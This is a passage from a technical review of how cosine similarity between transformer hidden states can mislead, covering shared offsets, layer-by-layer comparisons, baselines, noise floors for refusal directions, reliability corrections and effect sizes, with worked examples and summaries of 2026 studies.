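If three groups' hidden states share a component of length 10 and differ along one perpendicular axis, at positions 2, 1 and −1, the raw cosine distances are 0.005 between the groups at 2 and 1, 0.020 between those at 1 and −1, and 0.044 between those at 2 and −1. These distances are in the same order as the gaps between the positions. Subtracting the mean removes the shared component and moves the groups to about 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67. The first two now have a similarity of 1 with each other and −1 with the third, so cosine similarity no longer distinguishes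 a moderate group from an extreme one on the same side.

The overall mean was also not the right centre for any one type, because it averages over six different pairs of attribute names. Centring each type on its own mean would have been a fairer test, although cosine similarity would still ignore each state's distance from the centre. For questions about degree, such as how far apart two groups are, the ordinary distance between hidden states avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the origin.

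Averaging over templates worked better. Robbani described every group in the third person, in the first person, as a profile, and as a question with its answer, then averaged the four hidden states. Averaging reduces the part of the hidden state that depends on the combination of a particular group and a particular wording, but it does not remove the shared component. If these effects are independent across the four templates, their squared length falls to a quarter, while the part that depends only on the group stays the same.

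The correlation for race and religion rose from 0.07 to 0.27. Some of this increase may come from the choice of layer, because 0.27 is the highest value at any layer and the raw figure of 0.072 is for layer 17. But the results for this type clearly depended on the wording. In one attention head, the correlation was 0.16 with one template and 0.45 with another. A researcher who uses a single template cannot detect this variation, whatever they subtract afterwards.

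## Comparing one layer with another

The gap between the within-group and between-group curves can grow or shrink across layers while the groups stay exactly as far apart, because each point on the curves also depends on the shared component m, which changes from layer to layer. So curves that lie together in the early layers and separate around layer 15 do not by themselves show that the distinction emerges there.

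Suppose g is 0.5 and e is 1 at every layer, while m falls from 10 to 5. By the gap formula, the raw gap rises from 0.0049 to 0.019. The distance between any two hidden states is the same at both layers, but a reader of the plot would think that the later layer separates the groups almost four times as strongly. A reader can also miss a real change. If m doubles from 10 to 20 and g doubles from 0.5 to 1 while e stays at 1, the gap stays at 0.005 even though the groups are twice as far apart.

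Hidden states tend to get longer with depth. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) reports growth by a factor of 4.3 in GPT-2 small, 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base. This growth alone does not make the gap misleading, because if m, g and e all grew by the same factor, every cosine would stay the same. The gap becomes misleading when m grows faster or slower than g and e.

### Offsets and spreads in GPT-2 and Gemma-2

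Adler and colleagues measured how the general offset changes with depth. They took the 1,000 most frequent tokens in a sample of web text and averaged each token's hidden states over all its occurrences. At each layer, they recorded the length of the overall mean and the average distance of the 1,000 token averages from it. The table shows some of their measurements, where layer 0 is the input to the first layer. The last column gives a calculated raw gap between two hypothetical groups of tokens. Their offset is set to a tenth of the squared spread at every layer, so the groups are always equally distinct.

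| Model | Layer | Length of mean | Spread | Spread ÷ mean | Gap for equally distinct groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1 | 34.8 | 26.6 | 0.76 | 0.074 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 67.0 | 53.7 | 0.80 | 0.078 |
| GPT-2 | 11 | 166.3 | 78.6 | 0.47 | 0.037 |
| GPT-2 | 12 | 379.1 | 114.8 | 0.30 | 0.017 |
| Gemma-2 | 0 | 25.5 | 78.3 | 3.07 | 0.181 |
| Gemma-2 | 8 | 64.7 | 56.8 | 0.88 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-2 | 14 | 114.5 | 72.3 | 0.63 | 0.057 |
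| Gemma-2 | 20 | 185.3 | 139.0 | 0.75 | 0.072 |
| Gemma-2 | 26 | 424.3 | 280.6 | 0.66 | 0.061 |

In GPT-2, the mean grows almost sixfold over the last four layers while the spread only doubles. The gap would therefore fall by more than three quarters, and a researcher might conclude that the distinction is lost just before the output. In Gemma-2, the misleading drop comes earlier. The gap would shrink by about two thirds over the first 14 layers and then stay between 0.055 and 0.072.

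These figures describe token averages in ordinary text, and a template's contribution to m may change with depth in its own way.

### Film recommendations for different users

In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) asked six open-weight models to recommend films, books or games to a user, given a list of items the user had liked. The two versions of each prompt differed in one sentence stating the user's gender, age or race. The researchers compared the last token's hidden states at a quarter, half, three quarters and the full depth of each model, then combined the four cosine distances into one score. For the film prompts, the score averaged 0.006 for gender, 0.009 for age and 0.023 for race.

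The distances generally rose with depth. For race in the film prompts, the average distance across the six models was 0.00009 at a quarter of the depth, then 0.0018, 0.020 and finally 0.074. Lu and colleagues conclude that later layers often amplify internal differences.

For two prompts that share everything except the group offset, the cosine distance is 2g²/(m² + g² + e²), so it rises if g grows or m shrinks. The study reports no vector lengths, so either could be the cause. A change in m alone probably can't explain an 800-fold rise, since the hidden states would have to become 29 times shorter relative to the difference between them. It could explain smaller changes. For gender in the game prompts, Gemma-7B's distance fell from 0.038 at three quarters of the depth to 0.0067 at the end. If m makes up most of the hidden state, it would need to grow only 2.4 times longer relative to g to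 produce that drop. Over GPT-2's last four layers, the mean grew by about that much relative to the spread.

Also plotting the distance between two different users described by the same sentence would have ruled out a change in m as the explanation. The expected value of that distance is e²/(m² + g² + e²). Dividing the distance for a changed sentence by this distance gives 2g²/e², which does not depend on m. If this ratio rose with depth, the changed sentence would have a larger effect relative to the ordinary differences between users.

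The published scores also suggest that the distinction is present well before the distances become large. Lu and colleagues weighted the distance at each depth by how far above chance a probe could identify the user's attribute there. For race in the film prompts, Mistral-7B's weighted score was 0.070, the same as the unweighted average of its four distances. The weighted and unweighted averages are also close in several other conditions. The weights must have been nearly equal, so the probe did about as well a quarter of the way through the model, where the distance was 0.0001, as at the end, where it was 0.21.

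This is only an inference, because the researchers do not publish the probe's accuracy at each depth. Their table of distances also seems to contain an error, since Llama-8B has the same four values for gender and race in the film prompts.

### Fifteen pairs and the first token

In *Sensitivity-Positional Co-Localization in GQA Transformers*, Rao (2026) ranked the 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B by how strongly their hidden states differed between correct and incorrect versions of a text. Rao used 15 pairs of texts, five each for code, facts and mathematics. One pair gave the freezing point of water as 0°C in one version and 4°C in the other. Rao averaged the hidden states over all the tokens in each text and computed the cosine distance between the two averages in each pair.

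The average distance was 0.0051 at layer 0 and 0.00001 at layer 1. It then rose at every layer, reaching 0.0056 at layer 30 and 0.0162 at layer 31, the last. Rao describes the profile as monotonically increasing, which is true only from layer 1 onward, and interprets the increase as progressive semantic abstraction.

The massive activation at the first token could produce much of this shape. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these activations through seven Llama and Qwen models and found that late blocks cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign. The activations appear in the second layer of Llama 2 7B. In Llama 3 8B, the last feed-forward block cancels them.

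*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) gives the corresponding lengths for Llama-3.2-3B, a smaller relative of Rao's model. The first token's vector had a length of 20 after the first layer, about 594 from layer 5 to layer 20, and 248 after the last layer. In the middle of the model, it was about 14 times as long as the vectors at later positions. The first token's vector was the same for all eight prompts tested, which shared a start-of-text token.

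If the first token dominates the average, the cosine distance between two texts is roughly proportional to the squared length of their difference, divided by the squared length of the first token's vector. Each part of Rao's profile then has a simple explanation:

- **The fall from layer 0 to layer 1.** The distance shrank by a factor of 480. A vector that grows from 20 to 594 could reduce it by a factor of almost 900.
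- **The steady rise.** The first token's vector keeps roughly the same length through the middle layers while the other tokens' vectors grow. If they grew 4.4-fold, as the residual stream did in Qwen3-8B-Base, the distance would rise 19-fold even if correct and incorrect text were no more distinct than before.
- **The jump at layer 31.** The distance nearly tripled. A first-token vector that shrinks from 594 to 248 could raise it by a factor of up to 5.7.

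The lengths come from a different model, so this doesn't prove that the first token caused the profile. Rao could test it by leaving that token out of the average and reporting the length of the mean and of the difference at each layer. Leaving out the first token reversed a result in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026), which compares a measure of how models use their depth with a reference value. Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B fell on one side of the reference with the default averaging and on the other without the first token.

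Rao also tested the ranking by comparing a model with its ten highest-ranked layers fine-tuned (0 and 23 to 31) against one with ten randomly chosen layers fine-tuned. Fine-tuning the highest-ranked layers gave scores 3.5 to 15.8 percentage points higher than fine-tuning the random ones on six benchmarks. However, the random set contained no layer after 22, so the result may only mean that late layers were better to fine-tune in this setup. Comparing against the last ten layers would have been more informative. Both fine-tuned models also scored below the original model on every benchmark.

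### Curves that move in opposite directions

Some depth profiles are harder to explain by a change in m. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* compared last-token states in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct on reasoning problems in five languages. For the same problem in two languages, the similarity rose to a plateau in the middle layers and fell towards the end. For two different problems in the same language, it fell and then rose again.

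A longer m raises both similarities, so a change in m alone cannot move the curves in opposite directions. The problem's content probably has more influence on the hidden state in the middle layers, and its language has more influence near the output. The paper labels the stages "conceptualization", "reasoning" and "textualization", but the curves alone do not establish those functions, because similar content could produce similar states whether or not the model is reasoning.

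### Similarity between successive layers

Developers use the similarity between successive layers to find layers they can remove to make a model smaller and faster. If a layer's output points the same way as its input, they assume the layer does little and the model will work almost as well without it.

A layer can change the hidden state more than a high similarity might suggest. If a layer adds a vector perpendicular to the hidden state and a third as long, the similarity between input and output is still about 0.95, the fine-tuning paper's threshold for an "idle" layer. In the worked example with m = 10 and e = 1, a layer could add the entire group offset of 0.5, on which the model's answer depends, and the similarity would still be 0.999.

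The cosine similarity between a layer's input and output also depends on the length of the input hidden state. A perpendicular update of length 10 gives a similarity of 0.96 when the hidden state has a length of 35, and 0.995 when it has a length of 100. Late layers can therefore look less active because they add to a longer vector.

### A proof that a low-scoring layer can be crucial

Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, tested the assumption behind this method. Their "cosine-similarity score" is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output vectors for the same token, averaged over the tokens in each text and then over the texts. The name is confusing because a low score means high similarity. Developers would remove the layers with low scores.

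They proved that for any set of distinct inputs with labels, and any positive number ε, however small, there is a transformer with the following properties:

- One of its intermediate layers has a score of exactly ε, and every other layer has a higher score.
- The full model labels every input correctly.
- Without that layer, the model labels every input incorrectly.

The proof relies on a constructed model in which later layers amplify the crucial layer's small change, and the other layers score higher because they make large changes in coordinates that don't affect the answer.

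Suppose a hidden state has two coordinates, (10, −0.05), and the model's answer depends only on the sign of the second. One layer adds 0.1 to the second coordinate, giving (10, 0.05), and later layers multiply that coordinate by 1,000. The layer that added 0.1 has a score of only 0.00005, but removing that layer reverses the sign and so the answer. The large first coordinate hides the change, just as a large m hides a difference between groups.

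The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training produces them. To find out how often the score misleads in practice, Hinostroza and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo models and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. They left out the first two and last two layers, which clearly matter. The correlation between a layer's score and the change in accuracy was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Removing higher-scoring layers therefore tended to do more damage, as expected, but the score explained only 21%, 5% and 2% of the variance in that change.

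The clearest failure was layer 16 of OLMo. It had a very low score, yet removing it reduced accuracy by 66% on average and brought performance on one set of science questions down to chance.

The paper also reports that the score gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases. Exact ranks are hard to get right with 28 layers. Random guessing would be wrong in 96.4% of cases, and even a good measure would often miss by a place or two, so the more useful figure is the 53.6% of rankings that the researchers counted as substantially wrong.

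Averaging over tokens may be one reason important layers get low scores. Suppose a layer creates the massive activation at the first token of a 512-token text, turning that token's vector by 90 degrees and leaving the other tokens' vectors unchanged. Its score would be 1/512, or about 0.002. But the first position receives between 40% and 65% of all attention in the five models that Adler and colleagues examined, so removing the layer could disturb every later layer. Nobody has shown that this happens at layer 16 of OLMo.

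### Whether the score is still useful for removing layers

A layer's importance also depends on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo lowered accuracy by about 41% on a set of mathematics problems but by only 1% on a set of programming instructions. Cosine scores varied much less between datasets. Earlier researchers had concluded from such scores that the same layers matter for every task, but the accuracy measurements contradict this.

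Hinostroza and colleagues then removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B, choosing the layers either by cosine score or by measured accuracy loss. The original model's average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 70.0%. When they chose the layers separately for each task, accuracy was 59.5% with the cosine score and 67.5% with accuracy loss. When they removed the same layers for all tasks, accuracy was 60.1% with the cosine score and 65.0% with accuracy loss.

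The second comparison depended on the data used to choose the layers. When general web text replaced a mixture of the benchmarks' training data, the accuracy-based method reached only 50.2%, while the cosine score gave about 60% with any of the datasets. Computing the cosine scores took about nine minutes on average, compared with 4.6 hours for the accuracy-based method. The choice of method matters even less if developers plan to retrain the model afterwards, because a retrained model with a quarter of its layers removed at random performed about as well as the others.

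The score is a reasonable shortcut for making a model smaller, but it is poor evidence of what a layer contributes. A researcher who wants to claim that a layer does nothing should remove it and measure the result.

### What to plot beside the similarity curve

For comparisons between groups of prompts, three further quantities at each layer show why the similarity curve moves:

- **The length of the mean**, which is the length of the average of the two group means and estimates m.
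- **The length of the group difference**, which is the distance between the two group means and estimates 2g.
- **The within-group spread**, which is the typical distance of a hidden state from its own group's mean and estimates e. It is best to plot this separately for each group.

In the example at the start of this section, the first line falls by half and the other two stay flat, so the larger gap comes entirely from the change in the shared component. If all three lines rise by the same factor, the residual stream has grown but the groups are no more distinct. The groups become more distinct when the difference between them grows faster than the spread.

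The length of the difference is not enough by itself to compare layers. In the mortgage study, it grew with depth mostly because the whole residual stream grew. Dividing the length by the spread corrects for this growth. The ratio can still fall if a layer adds a lot of variation unrelated to the groups, even though a probe may separate them as well as before.

Someone who has only the cosine distances can recover approximate distances between hidden states from one extra number per layer. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found that the lengths of hidden states at a given layer varied little between prompts in seven models. If their typical length is L, then

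distance between two hidden states ≈ L × √(2 × cosine distance)

A cosine distance of 0.005 corresponds to a distance of 1 when L is 10 and a distance of 4 when L is 40. Publishing L for each layer would therefore let readers check whether a change in the curve reflects a change in the distances.

All these measurements should use the same tokens as the similarity curve. At the last layer, the hidden state should be recorded before the model's final normalisation step, which multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. This can change the angles as well as the lengths and create a jump at the end of the plot.

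## What similarity to expect when nothing differs

Whether a similarity of 0.95 is a close match depends on how similar unrelated prompts are in the same model. Researchers therefore need to compare it with the similarity that the same measurement gives when the difference of interest is absent. This reference value has to come from the same model, layer, token position and template as the result, because the shared component m depends on all four.

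### Unrelated prompts in different models

The simplest reference is the average similarity between unrelated prompts. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* gives averages of about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and 0.8 for Pythia-6.9B, based on 10,000 prompts taken from Wikipedia articles. These values changed little from layer to layer. A similarity of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of almost 80 degrees, so the hidden states of unrelated prompts don't have similarities near 1 in every model.

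Other models have much higher values. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that random pairs had an average similarity of 0.74 in CodeLlama, 0.84 in Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 in StarEncoder, at the layer where the average was lowest. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) reports anisotropy between 0.491 and 0.997 for twelve models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, with higher values in the smaller models.

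The model family alone is not enough to predict the similarity between unrelated texts. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* averaged hidden states over the tokens of each question and found that unrelated questions had a similarity of about 0.87 in two 70-billion-parameter Llama models and 0.9959 in a 1-billion-parameter one. These figures are far above the 0.2 for Llama-3.1-8B, but the models differ in size, the texts were all questions, and averaging over tokens raises similarity.

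The highest value comes from Mamba, a different kind of model that reads a text one token at a time and updates a fixed-size state with each one. This state is not a residual stream. Wagh and Singh (2026), in *Lost in State Space*, gave a Mamba model with 130 million parameters ten sentences on unrelated topics, including cats, quantum mechanics and stock markets. The raw states had an average similarity of 0.9999. When they averaged the model's outputs over the tokens, the same sentences had a similarity of 0.453. On a standard set of 1,500 sentence pairs, however, the averaged outputs had a similarity of 0.9966. Some of those pairs are close in meaning, but that hardly explains such a large difference, so the two calculations may have differed in some other way. A reference value taken from one experiment would have been badly wrong for the other.

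States with a similarity of 0.9999 can evidently still carry usable information, although Wagh and Singh argue that the raw states are too alike for a probe to learn from. A probe trained to recognise grammatical sentences put all 1,043 test sentences in the same class, which supports their argument. But another probe trained on raw states judged the sentiment of film reviews with 79.0% accuracy, compared with 84.4% for the averaged outputs.

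### Why the reference should share the template

The similarity between unrelated texts is too low a baseline for prompts that share a template. In the worked example with m = 10, g = 0.5 and e = 1, the shared component consists of a general offset of length 8 and a template contribution of length 6. Two unrelated texts with hidden states of the same length share only the general offset, so their similarity is 64/101.25, or 0.63. A doctor prompt and a patient prompt built from the template have a similarity of 0.985, which looks like a near-perfect match compared with 0.63.

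Two different doctor prompts on the same template have a similarity of 0.990. A doctor prompt and a patient prompt are less similar than one would expect from that figure if the model ignored the difference between doctor and patient. Pairs from the same group are therefore the stricter reference, provided that the scenarios vary as much within groups as between them. If the researcher centres the hidden states, the reference must also come from centred states, because subtracting the mean brings their average similarity close to 0.

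*Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* shows how to build a reference into the measurement. The researchers wanted to know whether the hidden states for a question in mixed English and Korean, for example, were closer to those for the English version or the Korean one. At each layer, they measured the average similarity μ between random English questions with different answers. They left the tokens of the instructions and chat template out of the average, then rescaled every similarity:

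rescaled similarity = (similarity − μ) / (1 − μ)

A value of 0 means the hidden states of two questions are as similar as those of unrelated questions, and 1 means they point in the same direction. Across the ten models in the main comparison, the reference ranged from 0.794 in Aya-Expanse-8B to 0.979 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. After rescaling, a raw difference of 0.005 therefore becomes 0.024 in Aya-Expanse-8B and 0.24 in Qwen3-30B-A3B.

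In the worked example, rescaling by the within-group similarity turns 0.985 into −0.5, whatever the length of m. Rescaling by the similarity between unrelated texts turns it into +0.96. When μ is close to 1, the formula is sensitive to small errors in μ. For example, estimating a true μ of 0.999 as 0.9995 doubles every rescaled difference. Rescaling can also exaggerate differences in the early layers, so the researchers plotted the unscaled differences in their layer-by-layer graph.

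### Theoretical and measured references

For some comparisons, we can calculate a reference value from theory. Two random vectors in d dimensions have an expected cosine similarity of 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016 for d = 4,096. Similarities between real hidden states usually vary more than this, because hidden states point in some directions more often than others.

In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers partly cancelled each other, with an average similarity of about −0.2. The researchers counted anything below −0.1 as a correction. For random vectors, −0.1 would be more than 6 standard deviations from the expected value. They also built a reference by pairing one layer's update for one token with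 the next layer's update for another. These mismatched pairs had an average similarity of −0.004 and a standard deviation of 0.033, twice the theoretical value for random vectors. Against this reference, −0.1 is only about 3 standard deviations from the average, which is still unusual but much less so than the theory suggests.

A measured reference can also be the wrong one. In an experiment on image classifiers, Yıldırım (2026, *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*) combined the sizes of one image's activations with the signs of another's. The classifier usually predicted the class of the image that supplied the signs. The combined state had a similarity of 0.7 to 0.8 with that image's own state, so a sceptic could say the two were practically the same. Yıldırım replied that unrelated images already have fairly similar states, and measured their similarity in the same model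 and layer.

But the combined state has the second image's signs by construction, which raises the similarity further. Yıldırım proves that this similarity equals the similarity between the two images' lists of absolute values. If the activations follow a bell curve centered on 0 and the two images have nothing in common, it is 2/π, or about 0.64. This is the better reference for the result of 0.7 to 0.8 because it uses the same construction. The classifier's predictions are stronger evidence than either comparison, as Yıldırım also argues.

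### The noise floor for a difference between group means

Estimated directions need a different reference. Subtracting the mean hidden state of one group from that of another gives the true difference plus sampling error, so two samples of prompts will give slightly different directions even if the model has not changed. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) derives the similarity to expect between two such estimates, called the noise floor.

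Suppose each group has n prompts and the hidden states have d dimensions. Within a group, each coordinate has standard deviation σ. Let s be the distance between the true group means, divided by σ. We split both groups in half at random and compute the difference between the group means in each half.

1. A single hidden state deviates from its group mean by a vector of squared length σ²d. Averaging n/2 of them reduces the expected squared error to 2σ²d/n.
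2. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's adds the two errors, which gives 4σ²d/n.
3. The errors in the two halves are independent, so in a high-dimensional space they are nearly perpendicular to each other and to the true difference. The dot product of the two estimates is therefore about s²σ², the squared length of the true difference.
4. Each estimate has a squared length of about s²σ² + 4σ²d/n.

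Dividing the dot product by the squared length gives

expected similarity ≈ 1 / (1 + 4/κ), where κ = n s² / d

Varshney measured s in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, whose hidden states have 1,536 dimensions, using 256 harmful requests and 256 harmless instructions. At layer 16, s was 61.33, which gives κ = 256 × 61.33² / 1,536 ≈ 627 and a noise floor of 1/(1 + 4/627) ≈ 0.994. Repeatedly splitting the real data gave almost the same value. At the six layers Varshney tested, the floor ranged from 0.978 to 0.994, and the formula was never off by more than 0.0008.

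In the notation of the worked example, the distance between the group means is 2g and σ²d is e², so the formula becomes 1/(1 + e²/(ng²)). The subtraction removes the shared component m. In the Qwen experiment, g was about 0.78 times as long as e. This offset is large, probably because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections and differed in much more than harmfulness. Groups that share a template will often have a smaller offset. The table applies the formula to several offsets.

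| Length of g relative to e | 50 prompts per group | 256 per group | 1,000 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 0.968 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.926 | 0.985 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.333 | 0.719 | 0.909 |
| 0.05 | 0.111 | 0.390 | 0.714 |

Sampling error also makes the groups look further apart than they are. If two groups have the same true mean, the squared distance between their measured means is about 2e²/n. In simulations with 2,048 dimensions and 256 samples per group, Varshney found that the uncorrected estimate of s was 5.00 when the true value was 3, and 4.03 when it was 0.5. Subtracting the expected error brought the estimates to 2.99 and 0.44. This correction made almost no difference for the harmful and harmless prompts, but it can matter a lot for groups that differ by a single word. The same correction applies to the length of the group difference in a layer-by-layer plot.

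The estimate of s also depends on the set of prompts. In Varshney's first measurement, a loading error left some harmless prompts incomplete, such as requests to summarise a passage without the passage. Correcting the error lowered s from 40.9 to 34.3 at layer 4 and raised it from 54.9 to 59.0 at layer 20.

### A published similarity of 0.996

Developers often quantise a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits so that it needs less memory. Chhabra and Khalili compared Llama-2-7B's refusal direction, which is associated with refusing harmful requests, before and after quantisation. They reported a similarity of 0.996 and concluded that quantisation had preserved the direction. They did not say how many prompts they used for this comparison.

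Varshney calculated what the noise floor would have been for different numbers of prompts. Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the calculation requires a guess about how s changes with the number of dimensions. If s stays at 61.33, the floor is 0.983 with 256 prompts per group and 0.996 with 1,024. If s grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, the floors are 0.994 and 0.998. The published figure could therefore be above or below the floor.

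These values are for directions estimated from half the prompts. Varshney also describes them as the agreement between two independent runs, but directions from two runs with n prompts per group have less error than directions from two halves. Repeating the derivation with full groups gives 1/(1 + 2/κ), which is 0.997 instead of 0.994 in the Qwen experiment. This version applies when comparing directions estimated from all the prompts.

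The paper's title is too strong. Unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions usually have a cosine similarity near 0, so 0.996, an angle of about 5 degrees, is good evidence that the two refusal directions are close. The number of prompts determines whether the remaining 0.004 is sampling error or a real change, and Varshney is right that the published figure isn't enough to tell which.

### Testing 8-bit and 4-bit versions

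Varshney then measured how quantisation changed the refusal direction in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, using 89 prompts per group. The similarity between the original and quantised directions was 0.9999 with 8-bit weights and 0.9647 with 4-bit weights. The formula gives a noise floor of 0.9820 for the original model.

Rounding errors from quantisation could lower the similarity to 0.9820 even if the 4-bit direction has not changed. Subtracting one group mean from the other cancels the error that is the same for every prompt, but not the error that varies between prompts. The quantised model may therefore give a noisier estimate of the same direction. A noise floor from the original model can't detect this, because it is calculated as if both models were equally noisy.

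Varshney therefore split the prompts in half 200 times and compared the two halves within the 4-bit model. Their average similarity was 0.9803, close to the original model's 0.9825, so the 4-bit model's estimates were hardly any noisier. If that average had been only 0.96, noise could have explained the result. Varshney's rule was to infer a rotation if the similarity fell more than two standard deviations below the average. The standard deviation across the splits was 0.0052, which put the cutoff at 0.9699, and the 4-bit result fell below it.

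This test is cautious for two reasons. The halves contained only about 44 prompts per group, while the directions being compared used all 89. Both versions of the model also received the same prompts, so they shared much of their sampling error, and the shared error could not make the two directions differ. If quantisation had had no effect, the similarity would have been much closer to 1 than to 0.98.

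For the same reason, the test could miss a rotation of up to about 14 degrees. Varshney therefore reports only that the 8-bit version showed no detectable movement, not that the direction was preserved. But a similarity of 0.9999 means the estimated direction moved by less than 1 degree, and with errors this small, the true direction can't have moved much further. The results come from one small model with simulated quantisation, so other models may respond differently.

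### When noise makes identical directions look different

Noise can also lead researchers to see a difference that isn't there. If the offset is g = 0.05e, two independent samples with 256 prompts per group will produce directions with an expected similarity of only 0.56, even though the true direction is the same in both. Someone who expected a similarity of 1 would conclude that the model represents the property differently in the two samples.

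A reliability estimate guards against this mistake. The reliability R of an estimated direction is the similarity one would expect if another researcher repeated the estimate with the same number of new prompts. For two directions with independent errors,

observed similarity ≈ true similarity × √(R₁R₂)

To estimate R, a researcher can split the prompts in half and compute the similarity h between the two resulting directions. Halves are noisier than the full sample, so h is too low. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects for this:

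R = 2h / (1 + h)

With h = 0.39, the Spearman–Brown formula gives R = 0.56. It also converts the noise floor 1/(1 + 4/κ) to 1/(1 + 2/κ), the value for two full runs. A single split can give a high or low value by chance, so researchers usually average over many random splits, as *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares only halves, so it doesn't need the Spearman–Brown step, and divides the similarity across the two sets of measurements by the similarity within each set.

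Noise also lowers correlations. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) examines how adding irrelevant text to a prompt changes models' accuracy on individual questions, using 20 runs with the text and 20 without. The correlations between models' changes in accuracy were near 0. Too few runs could have produced such low correlations even if the text affected the models similarly. But on one benchmark, the corrected reliability was at least 0.75 for all eight models, so noise would have reduced a true correlation by at most a quarter. The models therefore did differ in which questions were affected.

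Liu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models*, applied a reliability estimate to prompts on a shared template. They asked four models to classify 768 patients as having a high or low risk of diabetes. In one sentence of the prompt, they specified how much worse a missed case was than a false alarm, or the reverse. They computed the direction in which the hidden state moved when a missed case went from 2 to 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the direction in which it moved when a false alarm went from 2 to 20 times as bad as a missed case. A model that weighed the two errors correctly should become more inclined to answer "high" with the first change and "low" with the second, so one might expect the two directions to be roughly opposite.

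In Llama-3.1-70B, the directions were nearly the same. For the first 30 layers, their similarity stayed close to the split-half value, which is the most that could be expected even if the directions were identical. It then fell to about 0.8. Without the split-half value, a reader could not tell whether the early directions differed slightly or not at all. It seems that the early layers mainly encode that the number was larger, and only later layers encode which error it referred to.

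Reliability can also be worth checking when a low similarity seems conclusive. Jain and colleagues found similarities of only 0.08 to 0.12 between sycophancy directions from persona prompts and those from scenarios without personas. They had just 20 scenarios for each mode, so the scenario directions may have been noisy. But even if the reliability of the scenario directions was only 0.25 and the persona directions were perfectly reliable, the corrected similarities would be 0.16 to 0.24, still far below 1.

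One of Jeong's experiments, which compared models running at 16-bit and 8-bit precision, is less clear. The models wrote stories about 20 emotions, and Jeong calculated how similar the emotions' average hidden states were to one another. The rank correlation between the 16-bit and 8-bit similarities was only 0.215 for Mistral 7B and 0.527 for Llama 3.1 8B. Jeong attributes this to the change in precision.

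Each emotion had 50 stories, ten from each of five templates, but the models always chose the most likely next word. Repeating a prompt would normally produce the same story, leaving only about five different stories per emotion. A small rounding error can also change an early word and, with it, the rest of the story, so the two versions may have processed different texts. Comparing two sets of stories written at the same precision would show how much of the disagreement is unrelated to quantisation. Giving both versions identical texts, as Varshney did, would remove the problem.

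## Judging the size and significance of a gap

The same gap can look negligible or very large depending on the scale a researcher uses to report it. Its statistical significance also depends heavily on whether the researcher counts prompts, pairs or tokens as observations.

### One gap on several scales

The table gives the gap in the worked example (m = 10, g = 0.5 and e = 1) on four scales.

| Scale | Within groups | Between groups | Difference |
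|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.9901 | 0.9852 | 0.0049 lower |
| Angle | 8.1° | 9.9° | 22% wider |
| Cosine distance | 0.0099 | 0.0148 | 50% greater |
| Cosine similarity after centring | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.40 lower |

A fall in cosine similarity from 0.99 to 0.985 can be correctly reported as a drop of half a percentage point or as a 50% rise in cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity. The angle between the hidden states grows by less, about 22%, because cosine distance is roughly proportional to the square of the angle when the angle is small.

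The ratio of distances does not depend on m, so it is better than the raw gap for comparing layers or models. However, it becomes unreliable when both distances are tiny. If a paper reports distances of 0.0001 and 0.0002, the true ratio could be anything from 1 to 5 because of rounding alone.

None of these numbers measures how much the model's behaviour changes. In the worked example, the weight vector had a length of 8 along g, and the model answered yes with a probability of 98% for group A and 2% for group B. With a length of 0.8, the probabilities would be 60% and 40%, and with no weight on g, they would be equal. The hidden states, and therefore all the numbers in the table, would be the same in all three cases.

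### Cohen's d near the ceiling

Researchers often divide the raw gap by the standard deviation of the similarities to get Cohen's d. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and a d of 0.8 is large. These labels mean little when similarities are close to 1, because they then vary so little that even a tiny gap can produce a very large d.

To estimate d in the worked example, suppose that the remainders spread evenly over D dimensions, including the direction of g, and that each coordinate varies independently with a normal distribution. If m is much longer than g and e, the standard deviation of the pairwise similarities is approximately

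√((2e⁴ + 4g²e²) / D) / (m² + g² + e²)

This formula averages the variances of the within-group and between-group similarities and leaves out smaller terms. With 4,096 dimensions, it gives a standard deviation of 0.00027, so the gap of 0.0049 corresponds to a d of about 18. With the same amount of noise in 41 dimensions, the standard deviation is ten times as large and d is about 1.8. The raw gap and the ratio of distances are the same in both cases.

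Cohen's d over pairs also does not measure how well a probe could separate the groups. With 41 dimensions, a between-group pair is more similar than a within-group pair about one time in ten. But the group means are 6.4 standard deviations apart along g, so a threshold halfway between them would misclassify about one prompt in 1,500.

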